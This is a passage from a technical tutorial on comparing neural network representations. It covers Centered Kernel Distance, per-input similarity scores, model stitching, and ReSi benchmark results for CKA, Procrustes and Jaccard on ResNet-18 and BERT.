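### Centered Kernel Distance

Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) uses the same Gram matrices as CKA but skips the normalisation. With each matrix divided by its layer's number of neurons, the squared distance is

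CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L).

The main advantage is that CKD² has an unbiased estimate, which Xiong and colleagues derive for cases where both the inputs and the neurons are samples from larger populations. Squared Procrustes distance, like CKA, has no such estimate. The uncertainty shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the inputs' dimension. They suggest measuring this uncertainty by resampling inputs and neurons together, except when the distance is close to zero, where a permutation test is more reliable.

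CKD also obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful for grouping many seeds by similarity. But it depends on the overall size of the activations. In the four-picture example, the CKD between layer X and a copy with every activation doubled is 2.4 times the CKD between X and Y, although the CKA between X and the copy is 1. High-variance components and outliers also strongly influence CKD, as they do CKA. Xiong and colleagues do not present CKD as generally preferable, and its advantage in handling sampled neurons matters less to someone who can record every neuron.

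### Scoring each input separately

All of these measures produce one number for a whole set of inputs, which can hide a problem that affects only a few. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score for each input, which is the cosine similarity between that input's rows in the two Gram matrices. A high score means that the input's similarities to the other inputs follow a similar pattern in both representations.

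One study compared pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. CKA between the last hidden layers was above 0.9, but an average of 710 of the 10,000 test images had individual similarity scores below 0.85. The two networks predicted different classes most often for these images. When two predictions differ, at least one must be wrong, and most of the low-scoring images were misclassified.

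A developer can therefore use pointwise scores to choose which images to inspect after a drop in CKA. The scores do not show which network is at fault, and they can be high if both networks share a defect. Kolling and colleagues use the dot product, so an input with very large activations can still influence every other input's score.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. It joins the early layers of one network (the front) to the later layers of another (the back) through a simple trainable layer. For image networks, this layer usually computes weighted sums of the filter outputs at each position and adds a constant. Both original networks stay fixed during training. If the combined network performs well, the front's representation contains the information the back uses, in a form that a linear map can translate.

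This makes stitching a good follow-up to a low CKA score. In the two-layer linear network from the beginning, the stretched representation HA has a low CKA with H, but a stitching layer could learn A⁻¹ and restore the original outputs exactly. Stitching can also connect two layers of the same network, as in the replacement test from step 5. In the invented classifier, for example, it can connect layer 40 to layer 51.

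The result depends on how one trains the stitching layer. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, warn that training for correct final answers can be too lenient, because the new layer may exploit quirks of the back network. They also warn that training it to reproduce the back network's activations can be too strict, because this penalises differences that don't affect later layers.

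Two networks can also be stitched together well even if they rely on different evidence. Smith and colleagues earlier succeeded in stitching networks trained to use different visual cues. If one network recognises trucks by colour and another by shape, the stitching layer can learn to turn the first network's signal for "truck" into the second's, and the difference will not show up on ordinary photographs.

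Athanasiadis and colleagues address this by training the stitching layer on artificial images. They make each one by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the front network's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. The resulting image contains the cues that the front network uses, but not necessarily others. They then train the stitching layer to match the back network's response to these images, and test the combined network on ordinary ones. If the back network depends on cues that the front network doesn't use, its response to an artificial image will be wrong for the original photograph, and the stitched network will perform badly.

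This version exposed differences between networks that relied on different cues. It also showed that adversarially trained networks resemble ordinary ones less than standard stitching had suggested. Each comparison requires generating new images and training a layer, so the method is better suited to checking a few suspicious layers than to producing a full heat map.

### Which measures track behaviour

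The shortcut test described earlier is one of six in the ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues. Two of the others check whether less similar networks also differ more in accuracy or in their predicted probabilities. Two more check whether a measure can distinguish networks trained with random labels or altered inputs. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

No measure did best everywhere. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It measures neighbour overlap by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half.

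The table gives some results for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes and for the language model BERT, which classified film reviews. The first four rows are rank correlations. The last two measure how well the scores separate networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees, with a maximum of 1.

| Test | Network | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | ResNet-18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
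| Difference in accuracy | BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Difference in probabilities | ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Difference in probabilities | BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

CKA's correlation of 0.36 with differences in accuracy between ResNet-18 networks was the highest of the 24 measures, but it is too low to predict how much two particular networks will differ. The networks in the accuracy and probability tests differed only in their seed, so there may have been little difference to detect. CKA perfectly separated ResNet-18 networks by their reliance on a shortcut, but did poorly on the same test for BERT. A measure's success on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence that it will detect the same defect in another.

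Preprocessing also affects the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size. The scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86 at separating BERT models by how many of their training labels were random. At separating ResNet-18 networks by how much their training images were altered, the scaled version scored higher, 0.71 against 0.58.

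The benchmark used only the last hidden layer, except in its test of distance between layers, so its rankings may not hold for a block in the middle of a network. Islam and colleagues reran it with their own neighbour-based measure, which ranked first for images, while CKA still ranked clearly first for language. The measures that focus on close neighbours performed about equally well for graphs.
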